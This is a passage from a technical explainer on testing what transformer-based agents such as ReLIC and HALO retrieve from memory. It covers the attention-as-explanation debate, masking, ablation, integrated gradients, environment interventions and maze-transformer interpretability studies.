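Shah and colleagues keep 8 of the 192 to 3,840 entries in memory (4% to 0.2%). Each entry is one camera image or one past action, encoded on its own, which also avoids the problem of mixed tokens. An entry outside those eight cannot affect the decision through that layer at that moment, which is a stronger claim than any ReLIC attention map can support.

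The guarantee applies only within a layer, though. HALO has two retrieval layers, which can select different entries, and four local-attention layers that do not use top-k. Past actions are also entries, so a frame that influenced an earlier action can still have an effect through the record of that action. Even among the eight selected entries, a high score does not necessarily mean a large contribution.

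Without the extra training on questions about the past that Shah and colleagues also used, hard retrieval raised HALO's average success on four simulated tasks from 22% to 31%. The best value of k is less certain. Success was 40% with four entries, 52% with eight, 48% with 12, 33% with 16 and 44% with 24. If each figure is based on 50 attempts, as in their other simulated tests, chance alone could shift each one by about 7 points, which may account for much of the variation.

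A researcher cannot get the same guarantee for ReLIC by keeping only the eight highest scores in its attention map, because the original network also used the others. Blocking the others during the computation produces a different network, and masking tests compare the two.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over how far to trust attention scores predates these agents. It began with text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. By then, people routinely highlighted the high-scoring words in a text and presented them as the reason for the network's classification.

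Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention scores explain a model's predictions. They compared the scores with two other measures of a word's importance. Gradients show how much the output responds to a small change in the word, and leave-one-out records how much the output changes when the word is removed. The scores agreed only weakly to moderately with these measures, which agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace then altered the scores of trained networks, both by shuffling them at random among the words and by searching for the set of scores that differed most from the original while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance. Very different sets of scores often gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two contradictory sets of scores fit the same decision equally well, neither can be called its explanation.

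Other experiments from that year supported the same conclusion. As Brunner and colleagues summarise them, Serrano and Smith set attention scores to zero one after another and found that the decision changed sooner when they chose the order by gradients than when they chose it by the scores. Pruthi and colleagues showed that one can manipulate a network into displaying different attention with very little loss of accuracy.

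Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the alternative rows exist but questioned what they prove. Jain and Wallace had computed a separate row for each text with the rest of the network held fixed, so they had not shown that any one network would produce all of those rows. This is the same objection as the one about ReLIC's 32-number query. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the original predictions while attending differently. This was fairly easy, but the new scores did worse than the original ones on a simple diagnostic task, which suggests that the original scores had captured something about the texts that the new ones had not.

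Later work narrowed the claims on both sides. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the method of Wiegreffe and Pinter to other tasks. It reported that the method produced different attention for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. How easily attention can be replaced thus depends on the task. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) used the same alterations as Jain and Wallace. It again found only a modest correlation between attention and gradients in a recurrent network, but a higher one in a simpler network. It also noted that gradients are difficult to interpret, so a disagreement between the two does not show which one is wrong.

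Leave-one-out can mislead for robots because neighbouring frames often show the same object. Suppose 20 neighbouring frames show the same bowl and each has a score of 0.03. Removing one lowers the bowl's total only from 0.600 to 0.588, because the softmax redistributes the removed frame's score over the remaining frames. Leave-one-out would therefore give all 20 frames low importance, even if the decision depended entirely on the bowl. A weak correlation between leave-one-out and attention would then come from a flaw in the comparison rather than in the attention map.

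The dispute left a lasting distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which Kadem and Zheng credit to Wiegreffe and Pinter. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it describes what the network actually relies on. The bowl frame on top of ReLIC's floor plan is highly plausible, but faithfulness has to be tested by changing the network's computation and predicting what happens. If an explanation is faithful, removing what it marks as important should change the decision, and removing what it marks as unimportant should not. Kadem and Zheng warn that these tests go wrong when two components do the same job, since removing either one then changes little.

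In 2026 few specialists defend either of the 2019 titles literally. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention gives a partial but valuable signal, useful for forming hypotheses that must then be confirmed by intervention. Singh's survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) warns that visible weights "should not be equated with faithful causal explanation". The older reading persists in introductions to the subject. The textbook *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) lists interpretability among the advantages of attention, on the grounds that the weights show which positions the model treats as relevant, though it qualifies this with the word "some". Robotics papers often still present retrieved frames as the ones behind a decision, as Shah and colleagues do in describing HALO's memory. For hard retrieval, the claim is at least partly true by construction, because the frames that the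 policy did not retrieve had no part in that layer's output.

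## Testing what the memory is used for

Suppose ReLIC starts a new search for a bowl by turning the robot left, and one head gives its highest scores to two frames from episode 3 that show a bowl. To find out whether the robot turns left because of those frames, a researcher has to change the attention scores, a head, the recorded history or the house itself, and check whether the robot still turns left.

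### Masking past steps

A masking test blocks attention to chosen steps to see whether the decision needs them. The researcher hides those steps in the same way as the causal mask hides later ones, and the network produces new action probabilities. A common measure of how far they differ from the original ones is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), over all actions a

where p(a) is the original probability of an action and q(a) its probability under the mask. D is zero if nothing changes. If the probability of turning left falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of driving forward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, D is 0.83.

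Masking a step also raises the attention on the remaining steps, because the softmax redistributes the blocked attention over them. In the example with the bowl, the corridor and the apple, hiding the bowl raises the apple's score from 0.245 to 0.731. The robot may then change course because the head passes on three times as much from the apple step. A sink reduces this side effect. With a sink whose scaled dot product is 3, the apple's score rises only from 0.087 to 0.114, since most of the freed attention goes to the sink.

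The mask can cover one head, one layer or the whole network. If it covers every layer but only the current step's row, the network can still get the information from earlier steps of the current episode that attended to the bowl frames. To close this route, the researcher has to hide the frames from every later step and recompute all those tokens. (A token may also hold a result that the network computed at that step, a possibility that masking experiments in mazes address.)

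Some decisions are also sensitive to small disturbances. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) ran an early memory test on agents that played video games with a recurrent network. They shrank the network's memory vector by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. But they noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, whether or not it involved memory. A robot in a doorway may be similarly sensitive, so a masking experiment needs a control that hides the same number of randomly chosen steps at the same decision.

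Masking can also produce internal states that never occurred in training. Kadem and Zheng warn that a failure may then reflect the artificial state rather than the importance of what the researcher removed. The risk depends on the mask. Elawady and colleagues cleared ReLIC's history at the start of each training rollout and let it grow to 4,096 steps, so the network trained on histories with no earlier episodes, a few or many. Hiding a whole episode resembles one of those shorter histories, but hiding ten frames from the middle of an episode leaves a gap that never occurred in training.

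### Useful information and information the agent relies on

The agent trained without inter-episode attention shows that earlier episodes are useful in this task, but not whether a trained ReLIC relies on them. Masking the trained ReLIC's attention to earlier episodes tests whether it does.

Masking earlier episodes in a trained ReLIC can give a different result from training an agent without them. The agent trained without them had 500 million steps to learn other ways of searching, while the masked ReLIC gets no training to adjust. It could therefore do worse even if the hidden episodes contained little of use.

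ReLIC's success rate in its first episode, about 23%, is a good baseline. If a researcher hides all earlier episodes throughout the sixteenth, success should fall from 43% to about that level, because the network has the same information as at the start of a trial. A fall to 10% would mean that the mask itself also harmed performance. If success stayed at 43%, either the improvement would not depend on attention to earlier episodes, or the mask would be leaking information from them.

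### Forcing attention to chosen steps

In a forced-attention test, the researcher lets the head attend only to the chosen steps and checks whether the agent still makes the same decision. This tests whether those steps are enough for the decision, while masking them tests whether they are necessary. Kadem and Zheng note that current removal methods mainly test whether a component is necessary, so they do not show that it fully explains a behaviour.

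The tests give different results when the history contains repeated observations. Suppose the robot saw the same bowl on five visits to the kitchen, and any one visit is enough to send it back there. Masking one visit at a time would then change nothing, and forcing attention to any one would preserve the decision. Masking all five together would show that the robot needs at least one.

Forced attention can mislead in two ways. First, if only the chosen steps are left, their scores must sum to one, so a frame that originally scored 0.05 may supply the head's whole output. The robot might then act on a frame that normally has almost no effect. Leaving the sink available prevents some of this. Second, the decision may stay the same because it never depended on the past. A robot in a long corridor drives forward whichever frames it can attend to, so the test needs comparison runs with random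 steps and with no past steps.

### Switching off a head

Researchers also test a head by removing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs, which is less likely to create an unusual internal state.

Zero outputs are less unusual for ReLIC than for most networks, because its zero-attention heads already produce them. Elawady and colleagues also trained it with depth dropout at a rate of 0.1, which skips layers at random. ReLIC may therefore tolerate a missing head fairly well, although an inter-episode head that suddenly outputs zeros late in a trial could still be unusual.

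A head may matter even if removing it has little effect, because another head may do the same job. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads in language models that become active only after researchers remove another head. Removing heads in pairs helps detect this overlap. ReLIC has 32 heads, so researchers could test all 496 pairs on recorded decisions, though they could still miss a function shared by three or more heads.

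A large effect from removing an attention head is hard to interpret. One head can do several jobs, so removing it may spoil the robot's search because the robot no longer avoids furniture. Some heads suppress the output of others, so removing one can improve performance. Removing a head therefore shows that it matters but not which past steps matter. To find that out, the researcher has to mask steps within that head.

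### Deleting or replacing an episode

To test the effect of a whole episode, a researcher can remove it from the recording and recompute the keys and values of everything after it. If the remaining episodes keep their numbers, this gives exactly the same result as hiding the episode from all later steps in every layer. Renumbering them to close the gap also changes the rotations that encode the episode numbers. ReLIC should still work after renumbering, because its training shuffled the older episodes.

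Replacing an episode keeps the history at its original length. The replacement could be another search of the same house in which the bowl never came into view. If the robot then stops heading for the kitchen, the loss of the sighting is a likely reason, though the two searches also passed through different rooms. A replacement from a different house adds false information about the floor plan, so it tests something else.

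Deleting an episode from the robot's memory does not undo its effect on the robot's later movements. If the robot found the kitchen quickly in episode 9 because of what it saw in episode 3, the recording of episode 9 still shows the short route after the researcher deletes episode 3. To remove that effect, the researcher has to rerun the simulator from the end of episode 2, which produces a different history.

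*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) found that hiding old search results often preserved the accuracy of language-model agents that look up answers online. Consistent with this, the models gave 53.7% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to past search results, and the share of any single result fell from about 10% for the latest turn to about 0.7% after two turns. Unlike ReLIC, a text agent can copy what it learned from a page into its reasoning and then do without the page. But the attention scores are averages within each layer, so they could hide a single head that retrieves an old result.

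### Integrated gradients

Masking steps one at a time takes 2,455 runs for a 2,455-step history. A gradient covers all steps in one backward pass through the network. However, a gradient can be zero for a step that matters. Suppose that two frames show the same bowl, x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the bowl is visible in them and 0 if not, and the network's tendency to turn left is

F = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When both frames are at 1, a tiny change to either leaves F unchanged, so both gradients are zero. Masking either frame alone also leaves F at 1.

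Integrated gradients solve this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, for α from 0 to 1, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

In the example, the baseline is zero and the path raises both inputs together. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each frame gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is 1 here. For an agent, xᵢ is one number in a past step's token, and the researcher adds up the attributions of all the numbers in that token.

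The result depends on the baseline. A token of zeros is simple but corresponds to no real observation, and the average corridor frame is a better choice for measuring what a bowl adds to a corridor. The path from the baseline to the observed token also passes through mixtures of the two, which no camera image would produce. Greydanus and colleagues similarly objected that ordinary gradients on images can point towards unrealistic pictures. They instead blurred a small region of the screen and measured how much the policy changed.

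"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" tests its blurring method on agents with a known shortcut. The researchers added pixels to the game screen that encoded the move an expert would make, then trained one set of agents with these hints and another with random pixels in their place. Both sets seemed to play equally well, but the blurring method showed that only the first relied on the hints. Memory tests could be checked in a similar way, by training an agent on a task where one past frame holds the answer and seeing whether the test finds that frame.

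### Changing the world

An agent can also keep information outside its network. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues showed this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020) with a small gridworld called floor-memory. The agent starts on a tile of grass or sand and walks up a wide corridor that ends in a fork. Grass means the reward is on the left, and sand means it is on the right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the starting tile is out of sight when it has to choose.

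One of the two agents compared had an LSTM, a recurrent network with an internal memory. The other had no memory and chose each move from its current view alone. In ordinary runs, both went to the correct side almost every time.

Near the end of the corridor, Déletang and colleagues pushed the agent to the opposite wall and then let it continue. An agent that had stored the cue internally should cross back, while one that was following the nearest wall should continue on the wrong side. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs per case.

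| Probability of reaching the correct end | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The memoryless agent had moved to the correct side while it could still see the cue, and after that its position indicated the correct side. Before the push, both agents took the direct route to the correct side, so their paths did not distinguish them.

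An agent can solve a memory task without attending to the step where it saw the cue, so an attention map may not reveal how it remembers. In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) trained transformer agents to remember a cue in a gridworld, and an agent whose context held only the last three or five tokens still solved the task. In one solution, the agent waited for a time that depended on the cue, so it could later infer the cue from its time marker. In another, it kept turning right and back every two steps, depending on the cue, and could read the answer from its latest observations. An attention map for that agent would show high scores on a few recent frames that don't look important.

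The simulator puts ReLIC's robot at a random place at the start of each episode, so the robot's position cannot carry information from one episode to the next. It can carry information within an episode, so masking the frame that shows the bowl may have no effect once the robot has turned towards the kitchen. A researcher could turn the robot around mid-route and see whether it recovers. The position reading has to include this turn, or it will contradict the images.

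Changing the environment can also separate causes that always occur together. In another gridworld from Déletang and colleagues, one agent was trained with the floor type always matching the reward's location. It found the reward almost every time until they varied the location independently of the floor. Then it reached the correct side only about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor. In a house, the place where the robot saw a bowl may also be the place where it last succeeded, and moving the bowl separates the two.

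An agent may also fail after an object moves because the changed world is too unfamiliar. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent on rewards in the southern part of a room and then moved the reward elsewhere. It collected 98.6% of rewards in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The researcher therefore needs to check that the agent can find objects in the new place when they have been there from the start.

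### Diagnosing and editing a text agent's memory

Few studies go from attention scores to tests and then to a repair. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents built on two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The agents do text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), as well as online shopping (WebShop). For each task, the system retrieves a record of a similar earlier task and puts it in the prompt. The record is a list of segments, each with one observation, thought and action.

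Hong and colleagues first looked for heads that retrieve useful segments. They collected tasks that the agent failed without a record and solved with one, and had another language model mark the segment that led to the success. They then ranked all heads by their attention to that segment just before the key step. Masking the highest-ranked heads (ten in Qwen, five in Llama) removed most of the benefit of the records, while masking the same number of random heads had little effect. The comparison with random heads makes this much stronger evidence than an attention map alone.

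For each decision, they then added up the attention from the top five heads to each segment, leaving out the long observations, and corrected for prompt length. In Qwen, deleting the 20% of segments with the highest scores clearly hurt performance, while deleting the lowest 20% had little effect. The scores are sums over words, so longer segments can rank higher. Deleting a random 20% would have been a useful third comparison.

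When Hong and colleagues compared these scores with what the agent did, they found three patterns in failed tasks and one in successful tasks.

| Pattern | Example | Edit to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Attended but wrong | The agent attends to the right segment but opens the microwave instead of heating the mug, because the segment's wording suggests opening it | Correct or clarify the segment |
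| Missed | The agent should put bread on a countertop, but attention to the segment that describes this drops away at that step | Add keywords and task cues to the segment |
| Distracted | The agent should pick up soap, but an irrelevant segment about going to the sink gets more attention, and the agent goes to the sink | Strengthen the right segment and limit or add a warning to the distracting one |
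| Weakly used | The task succeeds, and seven segments, mostly moves from place to place, get little attention throughout | Shorten or delete segments that are also redundant |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger language model, makes the edits in two stages. It first compares the failed attempt with the record to find the earliest serious error and the segment that should have prevented it. It then receives the attention scores at the step where the error occurred, decides which pattern applies and rewrites the segments. The agent repeats the task with the new record, and the system keeps the edit only if the task succeeds or the reward rises enough. After two or three failed attempts, depending on the benchmark, the system restores the original record. For successful tasks, it keeps a shortened record only if the agent still succeeds.

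Hong and colleagues edited records on training tasks and measured performance on separate test tasks. The third column of scores comes from a version without the second stage, in which Gemini edits the records from the text alone.

| Agent and benchmark | No record | Original record | Edited from text alone | Edited with attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 41.8 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
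| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 29.9 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 56.7 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama, ALFWorld | 0.0 | 26.1 | 37.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 26.5 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama, WebShop | 33.1 | 41.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 |

Attention-guided editing gave the best score in all six cases and also shortened the records. But the version without attention scores also skips a round of analysis by Gemini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. A fairer control would keep that round and give it shuffled scores. Some gaps are also small. The ALFWorld percentages fit a test set of 134 tasks, so the difference between 77.6% and 81.3% is five tasks.

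Attention-guided editing helped most with records in the missed and distracted groups, especially the distracted one. For attended-but-wrong records, a competing method that summarises past tasks as general workflows did better. This makes sense, because the text shows bad wording but not misplaced attention. However, Gemini sorted the records into these groups with the help of the attention scores, so the groups were not defined independently of the method being tested.

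These patterns carry over to a robot searching a house, although camera frames are harder to edit than sentences. If the robot attends to the frame showing the bowl but drives to the wrong room, the attention map alone would make its memory appear to work.

### A proposed protocol for the house-search agent

The following protocol is a proposal, not a published experiment. It combines an attention measurement, a masking test and a change to the house.

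1. Choose a head with the goal probe. Run the probe in six of the twelve test houses and rank the 32 heads by how much of their goal-specific attention falls on frames that show the target. Use the top head, and run everything that follows in the other six houses.
2. Mask the head's top steps. Start a new episode whose target was in view earlier in the trial but was never the goal. Hide the 20 steps with the highest scores from this head for the whole episode. As a control, hide 20 random steps, grouped into runs of the same lengths, and repeat this with many random choices. Record D at the first step, before the robot's position can hold any information about the goal, and the success rate of the full episodes.
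3. Move the object. Leave only one object of the target type in the house, and let the robot see it in an early episode. Between episodes, move it to another room and make it the goal. Count how often the robot comes within two metres of the old place before it reaches the new one. For comparison, use the same house and starting points in trials where the object was in the new place from the beginning. This shows how often the robot passes the old place by chance.

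If the agent visits the old place in 35% of 100 episodes in one condition and 20% of 100 in the other, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. Detecting smaller differences would take more episodes.

Objects never moved during ReLIC's training trials, so the robot may behave erratically after it finds the old place empty. Its journey there is not affected, because the robot receives the same inputs as in an ordinary trial until the old or new place comes into view. This part of the test therefore avoids the unfamiliar states that masking can create.

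| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Hiding the top steps changes the decision much more than hiding random steps | The decision relies on those steps through this head |
| Neither mask changes the decision | The head is not needed, or other heads or frames supply the same information; hide every frame that shows the target from all heads and repeat |
| Both masks change the decision about equally | The decision is easy to tip or the mask does damage, so the result does not show that the top steps matter |
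| The robot goes to the old place more often than in the comparison trials | The robot acts on a remembered location |
| The robot goes to the old place no more often than in the comparison trials | The robot does not act on the remembered location, and any improvement over the trial comes from something else, such as the floor plan |
| The robot goes to the old place and stops there without the object in view | Memory outweighs the current camera image in the decision to stop |

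The second and third steps also need to be combined, because a robot can remember a location through heads other than the chosen one. If hiding the old sightings from this head reduces visits to the old place to the comparison level, the head supplies information the robot needs to get there. If masking the head lowers the success rate but the robot never favours the old place, the head probably helps the robot recognise a bowl, and the robot gets its route from another source.

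## Past steps that hold computed results: a gridworld and tree-maze study

If masking a bowl frame sends the robot the wrong way, the robot needed something from that past step, though not necessarily the image. From the second layer on, a token can also hold information from other steps, which the network may have combined into something no single observation contained, such as the direction of the bowl. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, found computed results of this kind in the tokens of a small transformer that has to find rewards in mazes.

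### The mazes and the network

The transformer has three layers. For each new maze, it receives a record of exploration followed by a query state, from which it must choose an action. Each token of the record holds one move: the state the agent left, the action, the state it reached and any reward. The weights stay fixed, so all the network's information about this maze comes from the record.

The mazes are either open grids of 5 by 5 states or trees of 127 states, in which the path forks in two at every level until the seventh and last. A tree has only one route between any two states. The network receives vectors of numbers instead of images, and these differ from maze to maze, so it cannot learn during training that a certain vector always marks a certain place.

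Fang and Rajan trained the network five times and analysed the best run. Their findings therefore apply to one set of weights, and the other four runs may have solved the mazes differently.

Fang and Rajan conclude that their network computes intermediate results, stores them in the tokens of past steps and retrieves them when it has to act. This differs from the two textbook ways of choosing an action in reinforcement learning. A model-free agent learns a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value, while a model-based agent keeps a map of which action leads where and searches it for a route.

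### The gridworld

Fang and Rajan used integrated gradients, which divide a decision among the inputs that produced it, to find which past steps mattered. Steps near the query state and near the goal received most of the attribution, and steps in between received little. This is evidence against a state-by-state search, which would need the states in between.

In masking tests, blocking attention hurt performance only in layer 2. High scores in the other layers may therefore belong to steps the network didn't need, at least as long as layer 2 was intact.

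Fang and Rajan then trained decoders, simple models that predict some quantity from the network's internal vectors. If a decoder succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain the quantity in an accessible form. Fang and Rajan could decode both a past step's position in the grid and its angle to the goal from that step's token.

The angle to the goal makes a search unnecessary. Suppose the query state is in column 1, row 1 and the goal is in column 4, row 3. The goal is three columns to the right and two rows up, at an angle of about 34 degrees. In an open grid, moving right or up shortens the route, regardless of the states in between. If a past step near the query state already holds the angle, the current step only has to retrieve it.

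This also shows that attribution and attention can differ. Integrated gradients trace a decision back through all layers to the original inputs. The goal can receive a large attribution because its location was used to compute the stored angle, even if the current step never attends to the goal directly. A late layer's attention map might then show only steps near the query state.

Attention among the past steps was local in early layers and more spread out in later ones. One would expect this if the network first combines neighbouring moves and then relates them to the rest of the grid, but the pattern is weak evidence on its own, since attention can also spread when a head has nothing specific to match.

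Decoding results also need a baseline. If neighbouring states have similar input vectors, a decoder might recover the position from the raw input, without any computation by the network. Training the same decoder on the vectors before the first layer would test for this. The angle to the goal is a safer finding, because a single move away from the goal does not reveal where the goal is.

### A tag for the route in the tree maze

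An angle would not help much in a tree, where two states can be close on paper and many moves apart. Going from one end point at the bottom to another can take 12 moves, six up and six down. But the route from the root to the reward is enough to choose an action anywhere in the tree:

- If the query state is on this route, move to the next state on it.
- If it is not, move back towards the root.

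In a small example tree with seven states, the root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. The reward is at E, so the route is A, B, E.

| Query state | Past moves that contain it | Moves on the route | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A to B, A to C | A to B | Go to B |
| B | A to B, B to D, B to E | A to B, B to E | Go to E |
| C | A to C, C to F, C to G | None | Go back to A |
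| D | B to D | None | Go back to B |

Each row needs only the past moves that contain the query state, provided that something tags the ones on the route. Fang and Rajan found such tags in the tokens. An observation includes the move itself, such as "the agent went from B to E," but whether that move is on the way from the root to the reward has to be computed from other moves and the reward's location.

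Forced-attention tests in the last layer support this account. Fang and Rajan found that attending only to tokens that contain the query state was enough. The network therefore does not need to attend, in that layer, to the step where it met the reward or to the moves between the query state and the reward. Any information it needs from those steps must already be in the tokens that contain the query state, or in the current step's vector from earlier layers.

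The second possibility matters because the restriction applied only to the last layer, and the current step had already attended to the record in earlier layers. Forced attention alone therefore cannot show that the past tokens hold the result. Decoding the tag from those tokens largely resolves this problem, because it shows directly that they contain the information.

The account also makes more specific predictions. For query state B in the small tree, the move from B to E should be enough by itself, but the move from B to D should not. For query state D, which is off the route, the move from B to D should be enough by itself. Swapping the token for a tagged move with the token for the same move in a maze whose reward is elsewhere should make the network choose the wrong branch.

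The base rate can make such tests misleading. If the reward is on the lowest level, the route contains seven of the 127 states, so "go back towards the root" is correct for about 95% of query states. A network that had lost all information about the route could still score well, as could a decoder that always answers "not on the route". Results for query states on the route should have their own column.

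*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that a transformer trained to find paths keeps, at each state's token, the set of states reachable from it, and merges two such sets at each layer, so that the reach can double every time. Fang and Rajan's network may have too few layers to find its tags this way. Two layers of doubling would extend the reach from one move to four, but the longest route from the root takes six. If the last layer only reads the tags, the first two must have found them some other way. The network may rely on what it learned about trees in general, since Fang and Rajan report that it represents mazes with different observations in an aligned form.

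### What the map would have suggested

In the tree maze, someone who had only the attention maps would see that in the last layer the current step attends to earlier visits to the same place. They would naturally conclude that the agent remembers what it did there last time. In the gridworld, they would see high scores near the query state and the goal, which would suggest that the agent recalls where it is and where the reward was.

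Both captions are right about which steps the network attends to but wrong about what it gets from them. The agent's move on its last visit to a fork may have been a mistake, in which case a network that simply repeated it would fail. The tag records whether the move was good, which the agent may not have known at the time.

In ReLIC, a first-layer head can therefore retrieve only a step's own input, while a head in a later layer can also retrieve computed results. The layer of the object detection head is unknown, so the head could be retrieving only images from its bowl frames, or computed results as well.

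ReLIC's causal mask limits what those results can be. If the robot passes a bowl in episode 3 while looking for an apple, the token from that moment cannot hold the route to the goal of episode 12, unless the network works out something for many possible targets in advance. But it could hold facts that are useful for any goal. The most valuable would be the robot's position in a single coordinate system for the whole house, because its position reading restarts with every episode. To test for this, a researcher could train a decoder on these tokens to predict the robot's distance and direction from where episode 1 started, and check it on houses not used for training.

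### Semicolons that hold a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found stored results where they would look like noise on an attention map. They trained transformers on mazes of up to 7 by 7 cells, written out as text. The text lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then gives the start and the target, and the network must write the path. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon.

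The study examined two six-layer networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan uses learned position markers and solved 96.6% of mazes. Terry uses rotary position encoding, as ReLIC does for episode numbers, and solved 94.3%. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells of the connection. This gathers information about the connection in the semicolon's token, where later layers can use it.

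A semicolon contains no information about the maze as an input. If a later head attended to semicolons, an observer might take them for attention sinks, and in BERT the separator tokens do contribute little. In the maze networks, however, each separator token holds a piece of the map, so an observer cannot distinguish the two cases from attention scores.

In Stan, the pattern also changes after position 100 of the text, where the heads attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection. A rule based only on the first 100 tokens would be slightly wrong.

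To interpret the semicolon tokens, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They used decision trees to find the features that indicate whether a given connection exists. Terry has one feature per connection, while Stan uses two, one common to semicolons in general and one for the particular connection.

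To check that the heads create these features, the study replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 mazes without that connection. The connection's feature changed when the replaced output came from a head that the attention patterns had identified. The intervention and the attention maps agreed in a layer where tokens are still unmixed and the maps are easiest to interpret.

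Spies and colleagues tested whether the features control the path by changing them, using 200 mazes for each connection feature. When they switched on the feature for a missing connection at every semicolon, the network could write a path through the wall. They also switched features off to remove connections. The features did control the path, though adding connections worked better than removing them.

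Switching on Stan's connection features worked in only 35% of cases, probably because half of its two-part code was already tied to other semicolons. Every removal failed, but this isn't evidence about the features, because the test mazes contained more connections than Stan had seen in training and it could not solve them even without intervention. Stan could cope with extra connections when Spies and colleagues added them as features instead of as text.

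Earlier work on maze transformers shows why the interventions were needed. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Nolte and colleagues found that a maze's connections could be read from a single token's vector, and that some heads followed the maze's layout. Spies and colleagues note that an earlier attempt, which used linear decoders to locate this information, struggled to change the network's behaviour by editing it. They think that editing along a single decoder direction also disturbed the general semicolon feature. So a quantity can be easy to decode even when editing along the decoder's direction is a poor way to control it.

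### Partial routes in unrelated tokens

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a six-layer network with one attention head per layer that finds paths in 16-node trees. It gave the whole correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Its input is a list of edges, each written as two tokens, followed by the goal and the root.

A decoder was used to recover an edge from the vector of the edge's second token. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.11 on the raw input and 1.00 after the first layer, which shows that the first layer created the stored edge. From the first token's vector, the decoder reached only 0.19, because the causal mask prevents that token from receiving anything from the second.

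The later layers then climb from the goal towards the root, one edge per layer. Five layers remain after the first has joined the edges, so they can climb at most five edges. To test this mechanism, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges, as expected if the head passes on that node and little else.

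For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the partial routes in tokens that act as working memory, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. The last token then merges these partial routes. An attention map would show the last token attending to a place in the edge list that has no obvious connection with the goal, and the edge written there would explain almost nothing about why the network needed that token.

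### Telling recall from a stored result

Brinkmann and colleagues' method of inserting vectors from another run could be adapted to test the house-search agent. For example, a head in layer 3 might attend to a frame from episode 3 in which the robot passed a bowl.

1. Replay the recorded trial and save the action probabilities.
2. Replay it again with the earlier steps taken from another house, but leave the bowl step itself unchanged. Save the bowl step's vector after layer 2.
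3. Return to the original trial, put the saved vector in place of the bowl step's own, and let layer 3 compute its key and value from it. Compare the action probabilities.

The image, goal and position reading are the same in both replays. If the robot now turns a different way, the decision depended on information from other steps stored in the token. If nothing changes, the observation alone was probably enough, or the robot did not need this step. Replacing the whole step with a corridor frame would distinguish these two cases. A second control, using earlier steps from a different search of the same house, would show how much of the effect comes from unfamiliar vectors and how much from the wrong house.

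Nobody appears to have published this test for an agent like ReLIC, and the maze results may not carry over. The maze networks are small, and Fang and Rajan's has one layer fewer than ReLIC. Its states are clean vectors, so the same place is easy to match, whereas a kitchen counter looks different from different angles. A robot's network would have to recognise the place before it could attach a result to it.

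Fang and Rajan's network also never decided where to explore, and it was given a record of the maze before it had to act. ReLIC builds its own history as it searches, so it has little to compute from early in a trial. Its goal also changes every episode, whereas the tag in the tree maze works because the reward is in one place.

Finally, each maze is a single stretch of context, so Fang and Rajan's results do not show whether a network can combine what it computed in separate episodes that start in different places. *Building Spatial World Models from Sparse Transitional Episodic Memories* comes closer, with a model that builds spatial maps from sparse, disjoint memories and predicts moves it has not observed. But that model was designed to do this, while ReLIC was trained only to find objects.
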